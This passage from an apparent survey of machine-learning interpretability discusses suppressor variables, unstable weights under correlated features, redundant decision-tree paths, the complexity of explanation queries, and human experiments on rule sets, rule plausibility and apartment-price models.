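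A few methods assigned no importance to the suppressor, and all of them use the statistics of the data as well as the model. Haufe and colleagues proposed one in 2014 that replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the table of homes, this covariance is zero for the surveyor's error. Brain researchers still use this correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

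*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to work out how unusual a patient's reading is for their age. A doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age could see the weight on age and reject a sound model. For the same reason, it is hard to check a model for discrimination by looking for a weight on sex or race, since the model may be using that feature to remove its influence on another feature. Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to glassbox models in general, including GAMs, sparse models and trees.

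They also say that suppressors are widespread in real data, but the proofs do not establish that, or how large the weights on suppressors usually are. Wilming and colleagues studied a linear model with two features, and they do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. Someone who knows where the data came from and what x2 stands for can see why the formula subtracts it. But the formula would look the same if x1 and x2 were independent features that each affected the price, so a reader can't tell from the weights alone which situation applies.

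### Duplicated features and unstable weights

Now suppose the agent has two records of each home's floor area, x1 from the land registry and x2 from a survey, and the two are always equal. Prices are again in thousands. The weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (10, −7) all give the same predictions because each pair adds up to 3. With any of these pairs, the predicted price of an 80-square-meter home is 240,000.

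But the three formulas suggest different explanations of the price. In one, only the registry's figure matters, and in another, only the survey's. In the third, a larger surveyed area lowers the price. Data in which the records agree can't show which formula is right, however much of it there is, because all three have exactly the same error on it.

The software's tie-breaking rule determines which one the agent sees. Tibshirani's lasso, which limits the total size of the weights ignoring their signs, rules out (10, −7), whose total is 17. It penalizes (3, 0), (0, 3) and an even split of (1.5, 1.5) equally, because each totals 3. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights, always selects the even split. Counting non-zero weights ranks (3, 0) and (0, 3) equally above the even split, so an agent who wanted a sparse model would discard one of the two records with no reason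 to choose between them. Huber and colleagues warn that when features are correlated, a modeler who lacks causal knowledge may discard the cause and keep something that merely depends on it.

Exact duplicates are easy to find and delete. Near-duplicates are more common, and they make the weights unstable. Suppose the agent fits the two weights to only two sales. The records agree on 80 square meters for one home, which sold for 240,000. For the other home they differ slightly, at 100 and 101. The weights then depend entirely on what that home sold for:

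| Price of the second home | Weight on registry area | Weight on surveyed area |
|---|---|---|
| 303,000 | 0 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 293,000 | 10 | −7 |

If a buyer had negotiated the price down by 10,000, the weight on surveyed area would have been −7 instead of 3. All three models still value a home at 270,000 when both records list it at 90 square meters. Their predictions differ widely only when the records differ. For a home listed at 90 in one record and 60 in the other, they predict 180,000, 270,000 and 480,000. More sales would stabilize the weights, but slowly, because only the small differences between the records show how to divide the total weight between them.

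Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, give high correlation between features as one reason brain maps made from linear weights are hard to interpret. Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, go further and say that linear coefficients can be interpreted only under a list of strict assumptions, including little or no correlation between features.

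Even when floor area is recorded only once, the size of its weight depends on the units. In the agent's original formula, area has a weight of 3,000 per square meter and age a weight of −1,000 per year, so area looks three times as important. In square feet, the same formula gives area a weight of about 279, and age looks more important. Huber and colleagues make this point with a tumor whose size has a weight of 0.3 when measured in square millimeters and 30 when measured in square centimeters. Modelers can avoid the problem by putting all features on a common scale, but that makes it harder to use the weights to calculate a price by hand.

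### Redundant paths in decision trees

A tree has no weights to misread, and the path that a case takes through it looks like a ready-made explanation. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who has missed a payment (x1 = 1) or gone bankrupt (x2 = 1). If y = 1 means a refusal, then y = x1 OR x2. A tree that tests x1 first has three paths:

- x1 = 1: refuse
- x1 = 0 and x2 = 1: refuse
- x1 = 0 and x2 = 0: lend

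The input (0, 1) represents an applicant who never missed a payment but went bankrupt. The path to the refusal contains two conditions, "x1 = 0, x2 = 1", though x2 = 1 is enough for a refusal. The applicant might reasonably wonder why a clean payment record counted against them, and anyone who assumes the first test is the most important would be wrong in this case. If the tree tested bankruptcy first, the unnecessary condition would instead appear in the path for applicants who missed a payment but never went bankrupt.

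The computer scientist João Marques-Silva and several colleagues have studied this redundancy. They call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing the values of those features guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the others, and if no feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. Other researchers use the term "sufficient reason" for any set that guarantees the prediction. For the bankrupt applicant, the only abductive explanation is x2.

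Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that the redundancy can grow without limit. Suppose a function outputs "yes" when at least one of m binary features is 1. Whichever feature the tree tests first, the output is "yes" if that feature is 1, and otherwise the same problem remains with one feature fewer. The tree's longest path to a "yes" therefore has m tests, of which the first m − 1 find a 0 and the last finds a 1. The last condition alone guarantees the "yes", so with 20 features, 19 of the path's 20 conditions are redundant. Every tree that represents the function correctly, including the smallest, has such a path.

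The redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public data sets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, and limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant, meaning they contained at least one unnecessary feature. Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees with redundant paths from textbooks and research papers, some from the early days of the field. Even in trees that other researchers had optimized to be sparse, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees, for the COMPAS data, had only five paths, and three were redundant.

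In deep trees, a path can be much longer than its abductive explanations. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had 40 tests, while its abductive explanations used five or six features. Some of the gap arises because ITI's trees can test the same feature several times.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. They worry that a doctor reading a path with unnecessary conditions may not focus on the symptoms that matter. As a remedy, they propose a program that tries dropping each feature on the path in turn and leaves it out if no path to a different prediction becomes possible. This took an average of 0.06 seconds for each Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. The result is in effect a post-hoc explanation of a glassbox model, but unlike explanations from LIME or SHAP,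 it is provably correct.

The conclusion depends heavily on equating interpretability with short explanations. Someone who sees the whole three-path tree can quickly tell that bankruptcy always leads to refusal. The redundancy matters more to someone who sees only their own path, or whose tree is too big to take in at once.

### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Finding one abductive explanation in a tree is fast, but finding the smallest can be slow. Suppose y = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), and all three features are 1. A program that drops x1 first is left with {x2, x3}, from which it can drop nothing more, so it misses the shorter explanation {x1}. Trying other orders would find it, but the number of orders grows very quickly as features are added.

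Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use differences like this to compare types of model. They count one type as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer can answer that question more easily about the first type. A question is easy if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For a hard question, known methods can take exponentially longer as the model grows, and computer scientists generally assume that no quick method exists. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible inputs, and each added feature doubles that number, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

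Barceló and colleagues analyzed questions about single cases, and Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added questions about a model's behavior on every possible input. The linear models here are classifiers that answer yes if the weighted sum reaches a threshold. The labels in brackets are the names of the complexity classes:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
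|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to alter this prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP) |
| Do these features settle this prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP) |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles this prediction? | Hard (NP) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ) |
| If these features are fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | Easy | Hard (#P) | Hard (#P) |
| Do these features settle every prediction? | Easy | Hard (coNP) | Hard (coNP) |
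| What is the smallest set that settles every prediction? | Easy | Hard (coNP) | Hard (coNP) |

All six questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks, although finding the smallest set of features that determines a single prediction is hard even for a tree. The questions about what determines or changes a single prediction are also easier for linear models than for networks. To that extent, the results agree with conventional wisdom. But neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, because each is easy on some questions that are hard for the other.

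The smallest set of features that settles a single prediction is easy to find in a linear model because each feature contributes separately. Suppose a bank lends if 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6, where each feature is 0 or 1, and an applicant has a 1 for every feature. A program can fix the features one at a time, largest contribution first, and assume the rest are 0. Fixing a guarantees a score of only 5, but fixing a and b guarantees 8, so those two features settle the decision. No single feature could, because a contributes the most and is not enough alone.

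Questions about all inputs are harder to answer. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 and the bank lends if 4a + 4b + c is at least 4. The feature c has a weight but never affects the decision, because 4a + 4b is always 0, 4 or 8, and adding 1 to 0 doesn't reach 4. If the threshold were 5, c would decide the outcome for everyone with exactly one of a and b. Finding out whether c ever affects a decision requires knowing whether the other weights can add up to a total just short of the threshold. With many features this becomes the subset-sum problem, a standard example of a computationally hard problem, which Bassan and colleagues use in their proof. The example also shows a weakness of sparsity as a proxy for complexity, because with a threshold of 4 the formula has three non-zero weights but only two features that matter.

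These two questions about every input are in the same complexity class for a linear model as for a neural network. Bassan and colleagues take this as support for the view, which they attribute to Molnar, that a linear model's weights may help to interpret single decisions but not the model's overall behavior. For decision trees, finding the smallest set of features that settles a single prediction is harder than finding the smallest set that settles every prediction. A single prediction may have exponentially many irreducible explanations, but only one irreducible set of features settles every prediction, so a program can find it by dropping features one at a time in any order.

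Counting is easy for a tree because each path covers a known share of the inputs. In the loan tree, two paths lead to refusal. The path x1 = 1 covers half of the possible inputs, and x1 = 0 with x2 = 1 covers a quarter, so the bank refuses three quarters of them. Counting is harder for a linear model because a program has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues found that a program can still quickly get a close approximation, or the exact count if the weights are small whole numbers, but that neither method works for networks. Medical scoring systems have such weights.

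Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under a further unproven assumption, finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is strictly harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to combinations of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to additive models.

All these results describe the worst case as models grow. Marques-Silva (2024) argues in *Logic-Based Explainability* that a problem that is hard in theory need not be hard in practice, contrary to widespread belief, since modern solvers handle many such problems well. Theoretical hardness hardly matters for a small model. A tree with ten features has 1,024 possible sets of features, and a computer can try them all quickly. The hard cases are large trees and long formulas, which few people would call simple.

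### Following the arithmetic and explaining the prediction

Defenders of simple models can appeal to Rudin's distinction between how a model works and how the world works. The mistakes in these examples come from reading causes into the weights, or from treating a path as the shortest reason for a decision, not from misreading what the model does. The weight of −1 on the surveyor's error accurately describes the formula, since the prediction falls by 1 if x2 rises by 1 and the valuation stays the same. Multiplying the inputs by the weights (10, −7) and adding the results gives the right total, and the loan tree did test for missed payments before it tested for bankruptcy. In Lipton's terms, a person can still simulate these models. A neural network trained on the same data could use the same suppressor, and a reader would be much less likely to notice.

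Researchers who study suppressors accept part of this. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of an "important" feature. A feature may influence the model's output, which for a linear model means having a non-zero weight, or it may be statistically related to the outcome in the world. The surveyor's error is important only in the first sense. The paper argues that the second should be required, because people often take an explanation to be about the world.

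Rudin's distinction is less helpful to people who have to act on a prediction. Haufe and colleagues point out that people want explanations in order to catch faulty models, make discoveries or decide what to change, and that all of these require knowing how the features relate to the outcome. The estate agent could raise a predicted price by entering a smaller surveyor's error, but no buyer would pay more for the home. Someone who understood the arithmetic could still expect a higher sale price if they did not know why the model used the surveyor's error.

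The mathematics shows that a large weight need not mean a strong relationship, but it doesn't show how often readers assume that it does, or whether a short warning would stop them. The complexity results have even less to do with readers, since they measure a computer's work. A computer can quickly count the refusals in a tree with a thousand tests, which no loan officer could do by eye. Finding the smallest reason is computationally hard for trees in general, but the same officer could probably spot it in a tree with three paths. Barceló and colleagues say that theirs is not the definitive notion of interpretability, and that most definitions refer to people. Izza and colleagues didn't test whether doctors find a path easier to use once a program has removed the unnecessary conditions. Some doctors might prefer to keep them as a record of what the model had checked.

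## Experiments that vary the size and form of one kind of model

Experimenters can test whether extra conditions make a model harder to understand by varying the size of one type of model and timing people as they use it. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) did this with decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules in no fixed order. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Much the same team recruited another 900 people for a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

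### Choosing food for aliens

The researchers told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat. In fact they wrote the rules by hand, so that they could control their form exactly. A shortened example from Narayanan and colleagues has two rules:

- weekend and raining → sad
- sad → vegetables and candy, or spices

Suppose it is a rainy weekend and the system recommends carrots and fudge. The first rule implies that the alien is sad, and the second implies that a sad alien wants either a spice or a vegetable with candy, so the recommendation fits. A list on the screen showed each food's group.

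Participants had no prior beliefs about what aliens eat, so they had to rely on the rules. The researchers also used a medical version with the same logic, replacing the weekend and the rain with symptoms and the foods with drugs, so that mistakes would seem more serious.

To vary the complexity, they used between two and ten rules, with either two or five terms in each rule's conclusion. They also included between one and five new concepts, such as "sad" in the example, which one rule defines and another uses. Some versions left such concepts unnamed, which would turn the example into the single rule "weekend and raining → vegetables and candy, or spices". In separate experiments, they varied how many times the observed facts, such as the rain, appeared in the rules.

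In the 2018 study, participants only checked whether a recommendation fit the rules. In the 2019 study, they also chose a suitable meal themselves, which tests simulatability directly, and judged whether changing one fact, such as the weather from rain to sun, would change the verdict on a given meal.

### What slowed people down

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

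| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +3.8* | +3.3* | +1.0 | +1.2* |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4* |
| One more new concept | +8.4* | +4.6* | +5.9* | +6.0* |
| Leaving the concepts unnamed | −15.3* | −11.8* | −7.9* | −13.0* |
| One more repetition of the facts | +2.4* | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

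(The text of the 2019 paper attributes the significant effects of length to the food version, but its regression table has them in the medical one.)

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, the conference version of the follow-up, rank new concepts as the most burdensome kind of complexity, followed by size and then repetition. In that study, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine. In the 2018 study, however, the same increase in rules added 26 to 30 seconds, roughly as much as four extra concepts did. Repetition mattered least in both studies, but it is less clear whether concepts or rules matter most.

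Adding a concept also changes a model's complexity by a different amount than adding a rule. Participants had to work through every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skip a rule that did not apply. In Lipton's terms, extra rules mainly made the model bigger, while extra concepts added to the work needed for a single prediction. Counting only the rules in these decision sets would miss that added work.

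The researchers had expected names for the concepts to save time, but the names slowed people down. A name may give the reader another line to find. Some names were also strange, such as "windy", which in one item meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. A doctor might do better with a familiar term such as "high blood pressure", though there is little evidence for that. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that intermediate concepts should make a set of rules easier to understand when they shorten it a lot. For example, checking whether an odd number of five conditions hold takes 16 rules, but only eight if the rules can use three intermediate concepts. Yet they also report an experiment with small logic programs about family relations, in which meaningful names did not consistently speed people up.

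### Slower answers and wrong answers

Complexity had much less effect on whether people answered correctly. In 2019, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. In the medical version in 2018, people made slightly more mistakes when there were more rules and slightly fewer when there were more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder items may make people think more slowly and carefully, but the improvement with more new concepts did not recur in the follow-up.

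The instructions probably explain some of this. Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people who found an item hard could take longer over it. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, people would make more mistakes instead of taking longer. Both teams also excluded people who got too many practice questions wrong, which left 452 of the 600 participants in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019. Many of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but this rule would also have excluded anyone who found even short rule sets baffling.

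How hard a set of rules was to use depended at least as much on the question people had to answer as on the number of rules. In the 2019 experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to choose a meal, and they got more of those questions wrong. Adding eight rules slowed them down by less. Participants mostly rated tasks as harder when they took longer. Lage and colleagues point out that this may have little to do with understanding, because people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour from tasks they can finish quickly.

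Experiments with other models support the view that larger models slow people down, and some suggest that they also cause mistakes. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) reports an experiment that varied the structure of decision trees and timed people as they classified cases and explained the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues say that it found a clear relationship between complexity and interpretability. They also describe a 2011 study by Johan Huysmans and colleagues in which larger models made people slower, less confident and less accurate, although some parts of the study showed a weaker pattern. People also found the eight-feature linear model for pricing apartments harder to simulate than the two-feature one.

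In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, researchers used decision trees to train people to recognize suspected cancer cases themselves, so people had to learn the trees by heart. A tree with too few rules would leave out useful knowledge, but one with too many would overload the learner. People's comprehension correlated with characteristics of the trees, so the researchers trained a second model to predict from these characteristics how well people would understand a given tree. The second model learned from test results how much each characteristic matters, so the researchers didn't have to assume this in advance.

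### Studies in which people favored larger models

The alien experiments deliberately kept participants from using prior knowledge. This makes the timings easier to interpret, but it also removes the main reason someone might want a longer model, which is that they know why the extra conditions matter.

Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011) took into account what people already knew about a model's subject. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, 100 students compared pairs of models that several tree and rule learning programs had produced from two data sets. Allahyari and Lavesson expected the students to know something about the subject of the first, labor agreements, but to be unfamiliar with that of the second, contact lenses. The students judged the larger models more understandable for labor agreements and the smaller ones more understandable for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson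 thought the extra steps and attributes might even have improved people's understanding of the decision when the subject was familiar.

The result fits Gelman's view that a model can become easier to interpret when it includes the factors people know to be important. But the study only collected the students' opinions and did not test whether they could use the larger models correctly. The two data sets also differ in many ways besides familiarity. A stronger test would give the same models to people who know the subject and people who do not.

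Igor Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model that listed every attribute of the patient with its weight for or against the diagnosis. These experts would probably not have liked the shortened paths that Izza and colleagues' program produces.

Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found something similar when they varied how sound a recommendation system's explanations were (whether they contained nothing but the truth) and how complete (whether they contained the whole truth). Completeness was important for forming an accurate mental model, a person's internal picture of how the system works. This goes further than a preference for more detail, since it concerns what people understood. But the study was qualitative, and it varied the explanations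 rather than the size of the system, so it doesn't rule out that people could need a complete explanation and still find a smaller system easier to learn.

More detail can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision-support software in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but made users rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but reduced trust.

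### Plausible rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues think these studies conflict partly because researchers use "interpretable" for several different things. They call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes in applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what people already know, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but neither justifiable nor plausible. A rule can also be justifiable without being plausible. Cities where musicians have made many records may well be good places to live, but people found this reason less convincing than the fact that a city had hosted the Olympics.

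Short rules often do badly on plausibility because rule-learning programs search for the quickest way to tell one class from another. For example, a trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from other animals. Adding gray skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better idea of what an elephant is, although these extra conditions don't improve the classification.

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed pairs of rules to online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada to see which kind they preferred. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, and in nearly every pair the two were about equally accurate. In one pair, the shorter rule classed a mushroom as edible because of its odor alone, while the longer one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly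 they felt about it. The researchers chose topics that people would understand without being able to tell which rules were true.

The correlations below can range from −1 to 1, and a positive number means that people tended to prefer the longer rule. Asterisks again mark statistical significance.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a test of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
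| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37* | 0.28* |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20* | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Movies | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |

People did not significantly prefer the shorter rules on any subject, and on two they preferred the longer ones. The mushroom result is the strongest but comes from only ten pairs, so a few unusually convincing rules could have produced much of it.

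### Why longer rules can be more convincing

A preference for longer rules might come from sound judgment or from a mistake, and Fürnkranz and colleagues tested several possible mistakes.

They started with the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists usually illustrate with a fictional woman called Linda. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice, 85% of people in the original experiment thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people may misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually means both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. A person who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it applies to fewer.

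The researchers therefore gave a new group an entry quiz with questions in which one rule had contradictory conditions and so could never apply. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms (last column of the table). Misreading "and" seems to explain part of the preference. But the new questions also made the quiz much harder. On mushrooms, 44% of people failed it, compared with 13% before, so those who remained may have been more careful in other ways too.

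Another experiment tested whether people neglect sample size. In one pair of rules about movies, the shorter rule said that English-language films get bad ratings, which was true of 518 of 995 films, or 52%. The longer rule applied only to English-language films from 2010 and was right about 29 of 55, or 53%. The percentages are almost the same, but the shorter rule has far more evidence behind it. When participants saw these figures, they favored rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24) and ignored the number of films. Adding conditions often raises the percentage while reducing the number of cases, so readers who ignore the number will tend to favor longer rules.

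A single convincing condition may also be enough to make a rule seem plausible. Other participants rated how relevant each condition was, and for cities, the rating of a rule's most relevant condition correlated with the rule's plausibility at 0.31. For mushrooms, the correlation was 0.27 for a rule's most relevant attribute but slightly negative for the average relevance of its attributes. A longer rule has more chances to include a condition the reader finds important. Fürnkranz and colleagues also suspected that people favor rules containing things they recognize, but they found no significant effect when they estimated recognition from the links between Wikipedia articles.

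These results are evidence against the assumption that people find short rules more convincing, but they don't justify giving people long ones. Someone who accepts a rule after misreading "and" has understood it less well than someone who rejects it. Plausibility matters if doctors refuse to use a model that seems too crude, as Kononenko's experts did, but researchers have to measure it separately from comprehension. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not ask participants to apply the rules, and none of the participants were experts. Someone who knows mushrooms would probably have judged the odor rule quite differently.

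### Equally good solutions that are not equally clear

Other features of a model or its output may matter more than length. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in a packing problem. A packing problem is useful here because a computer can find many equally good solutions to it, although it is not a predictive model.

The task is to put items into bins of limited capacity so that the total size of the packed items is as large as possible. Suppose there are two bins, with capacities of 10 and 6, and four items, of sizes 6, 5, 4 and 1. Both of these solutions pack everything:

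| | Bin of 10 | Bin of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 6, 4 | 5, 1 |
| Solution B | 5, 4, 1 | 6 |

Solution A is what someone would get with a greedy method, starting with the largest bin, putting in the largest item that fits, and continuing in the same way. Solution B puts three of the four items elsewhere. Pegler and colleagues counted such differences to measure how far a solution departs from the greedy method. They also measured how simple each bin's contents were, counting a bin as simpler if it held few items and was nearly full or nearly empty. Finally, they measured how well the display sorted the bins and items by size.

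Seventy-three people practiced solving the problem, then compared pairs of equally good solutions and said which was easier to understand. All three features predicted their choices. A one-standard-deviation difference in visual order made people about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the less orderly solution. The effect was about 8 points for departing from the greedy method and 6 for more complicated bins. An earlier exploratory study had found effects in the same direction, and the researchers registered their predictions before collecting the new data.

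Sorting the display doesn't change the solution, so the effect of visual order can't be due to the solution's complexity. The effect of the greedy method suggests that people find an answer clearer if they can see how they might have reached it themselves. Counting items and bins would not capture either effect.

However, the features explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices. The choices were not random, since 64 of the 73 were consistent when the researchers checked whether someone who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Something else must account for most of the differences. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have picked the tidier-looking solution without understanding it any better. They suggest asking people to finish an incomplete solution or find an error in one, which would show whether the preferred solutions are easier to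 work with.

### Fitting GAMs to individual people

If people disagree about which models are clear, a designer could give each person a different one. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* tried this with 108 people who had at least two years of management experience. They played managers of a bicycle rental company and used a GAM that predicted demand from the time, the temperature and a few other features. The researchers had prepared 92 GAMs with similar accuracy. These had one to three pairwise terms and differed in how smooth their curves were, and some left out a feature or two.

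Everyone first rated how helpful various models were for drawing conclusions about the business. A program used the ratings from 53 participants to work out what they liked, then gave them a model to match. The other 55 got one of the 92 models at random. Everyone then wrote five insights for the company.

The program settled on 44 different models for its 53 users. The researchers take this as evidence that people's needs differ, but it is weak evidence by itself, because picking at random for 53 people would also have produced about 40 different models. Their better evidence is that individuals rated particular settings more consistently than chance would predict. People were divided on some settings and largely agreed on others. For example, almost nobody liked the models that forced demand to move in only one direction as the wind got stronger.

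Getting a preferred model did not help people produce better insights. The personalized group averaged 1.82 out of six points per insight and the random group 1.88, a difference well within chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in how easy they found their models or how much effort they needed. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too simple to reveal a benefit, and most participants just described what the plots showed. Both groups were satisfied with their models and rated their usefulness almost identically, at 5.98 and 5.97, although their insights had received less than a third of the available points.

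## Experiments that show or hide a model's workings

The bicycle-rental managers and the people who chose meals for aliens all had a model to look at. Such experiments can show that one readable model is easier to use than another, but not whether reading a model helps at all. To test that, researchers have to give some people the predictions without the workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment. They think nobody can measure interpretability directly, so they measured what people did with the model.

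### Pricing apartments

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They saw eight features of each apartment: its floor area, its maintenance fee, the number of bedrooms, of bathrooms and of rooms in total, how long it had been for sale, and how far it was from the subway and from a school. Four groups also had help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

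The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers built the eight-feature model by keeping these three numbers and fitting weights for the other six features. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. For the main part of the test, they picked apartments for which the two models' predictions agreed after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. They also assigned participants to versions of the model at random. Any systematic difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the model looked.

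Participants first practiced on ten apartments. For each one they saw the model's prediction, made their own estimate and then learned the real price. In the test they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. If m is the model's prediction, u_m is the participant's guess at it, and u_a is the participant's own estimate of the price, then

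- simulation error is |m − u_m|
- deviation is |m − u_a|

Simulation error measures how well someone can work out what the model will predict, and deviation measures how closely they follow it. In the third experiment, people estimated the price both before seeing the prediction (u1) and afterwards (u2), which allows a third measure:

- weight of advice is |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

This is how far people moved toward the prediction, as a share of the distance they could have moved.

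One test apartment had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000, or $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1,000,000. Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $800,000, then sees the prediction and estimates the price at $900,000. Their simulation error is $200,000 and their deviation is $100,000. If the $800,000 had instead been their own first estimate of the price, their weight of advice would be 100,000 / 200,000, or 0.5. A weight of 1 means they adopted the model's prediction, and 0 means they ignored it.

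Low deviation is desirable only when the model is more accurate than the person. The model was more accurate on the ordinary apartments, but the researchers also included some that it badly overpriced.

### Easier to predict, but no more persuasive

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model | Simulation error | Deviation | Error of own estimate |
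|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were by far the best at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001), which is good evidence that a small, visible model is easier to simulate. But people who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people whose model was hidden. The hidden-model group had only the model's earlier predictions to go by, ten from the practice round and one more after each guess in the test. People with the eight-feature formula saw those predictions too, so the formula seems to have hindered them more than it helped.

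Even the best group had an average error of $132,000. Anyone who did the two-feature sum would have matched the model's prediction almost exactly, so the error suggests that many people made a rough guess instead of calculating.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. The average deviations were $155,000 and $151,000, a difference well within chance (p = 0.5). People would have made better estimates by following the two-feature model more closely, because it was wrong by only about $178,000 on average for these apartments. Participants who saw the two-feature model's workings said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

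New York prices are unusually high, and people unfamiliar with them might have behaved oddly. The second experiment therefore repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median. People again simulated the visible two-feature model most accurately, with an average error of $12,000, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 for the others. As before, they followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.63). The small difference in confidence did not reappear.

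### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments in each test had unusual layouts. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at

3 × 350,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the same apartment would have had a predicted price of $816,000. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how much space is left for anything else, so the two extra bathrooms nearly double the predicted price. The eight-feature model made almost the same prediction, and everyone saw $1.5 million.

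People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's mistaken price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The two groups with visible weights priced the apartment at an average of $1.38 million and $1.48 million, and the two groups with hidden weights at $1.25 million and $1.36 million. The second experiment found the same effect (p < 0.001). The researchers' intuition had been that seeing the weights would help people catch the mistake, though they had registered only a prediction that the groups would differ. People with hidden weights had followed the model at least as closely on the ordinary apartments, so they were not simply giving it less attention.

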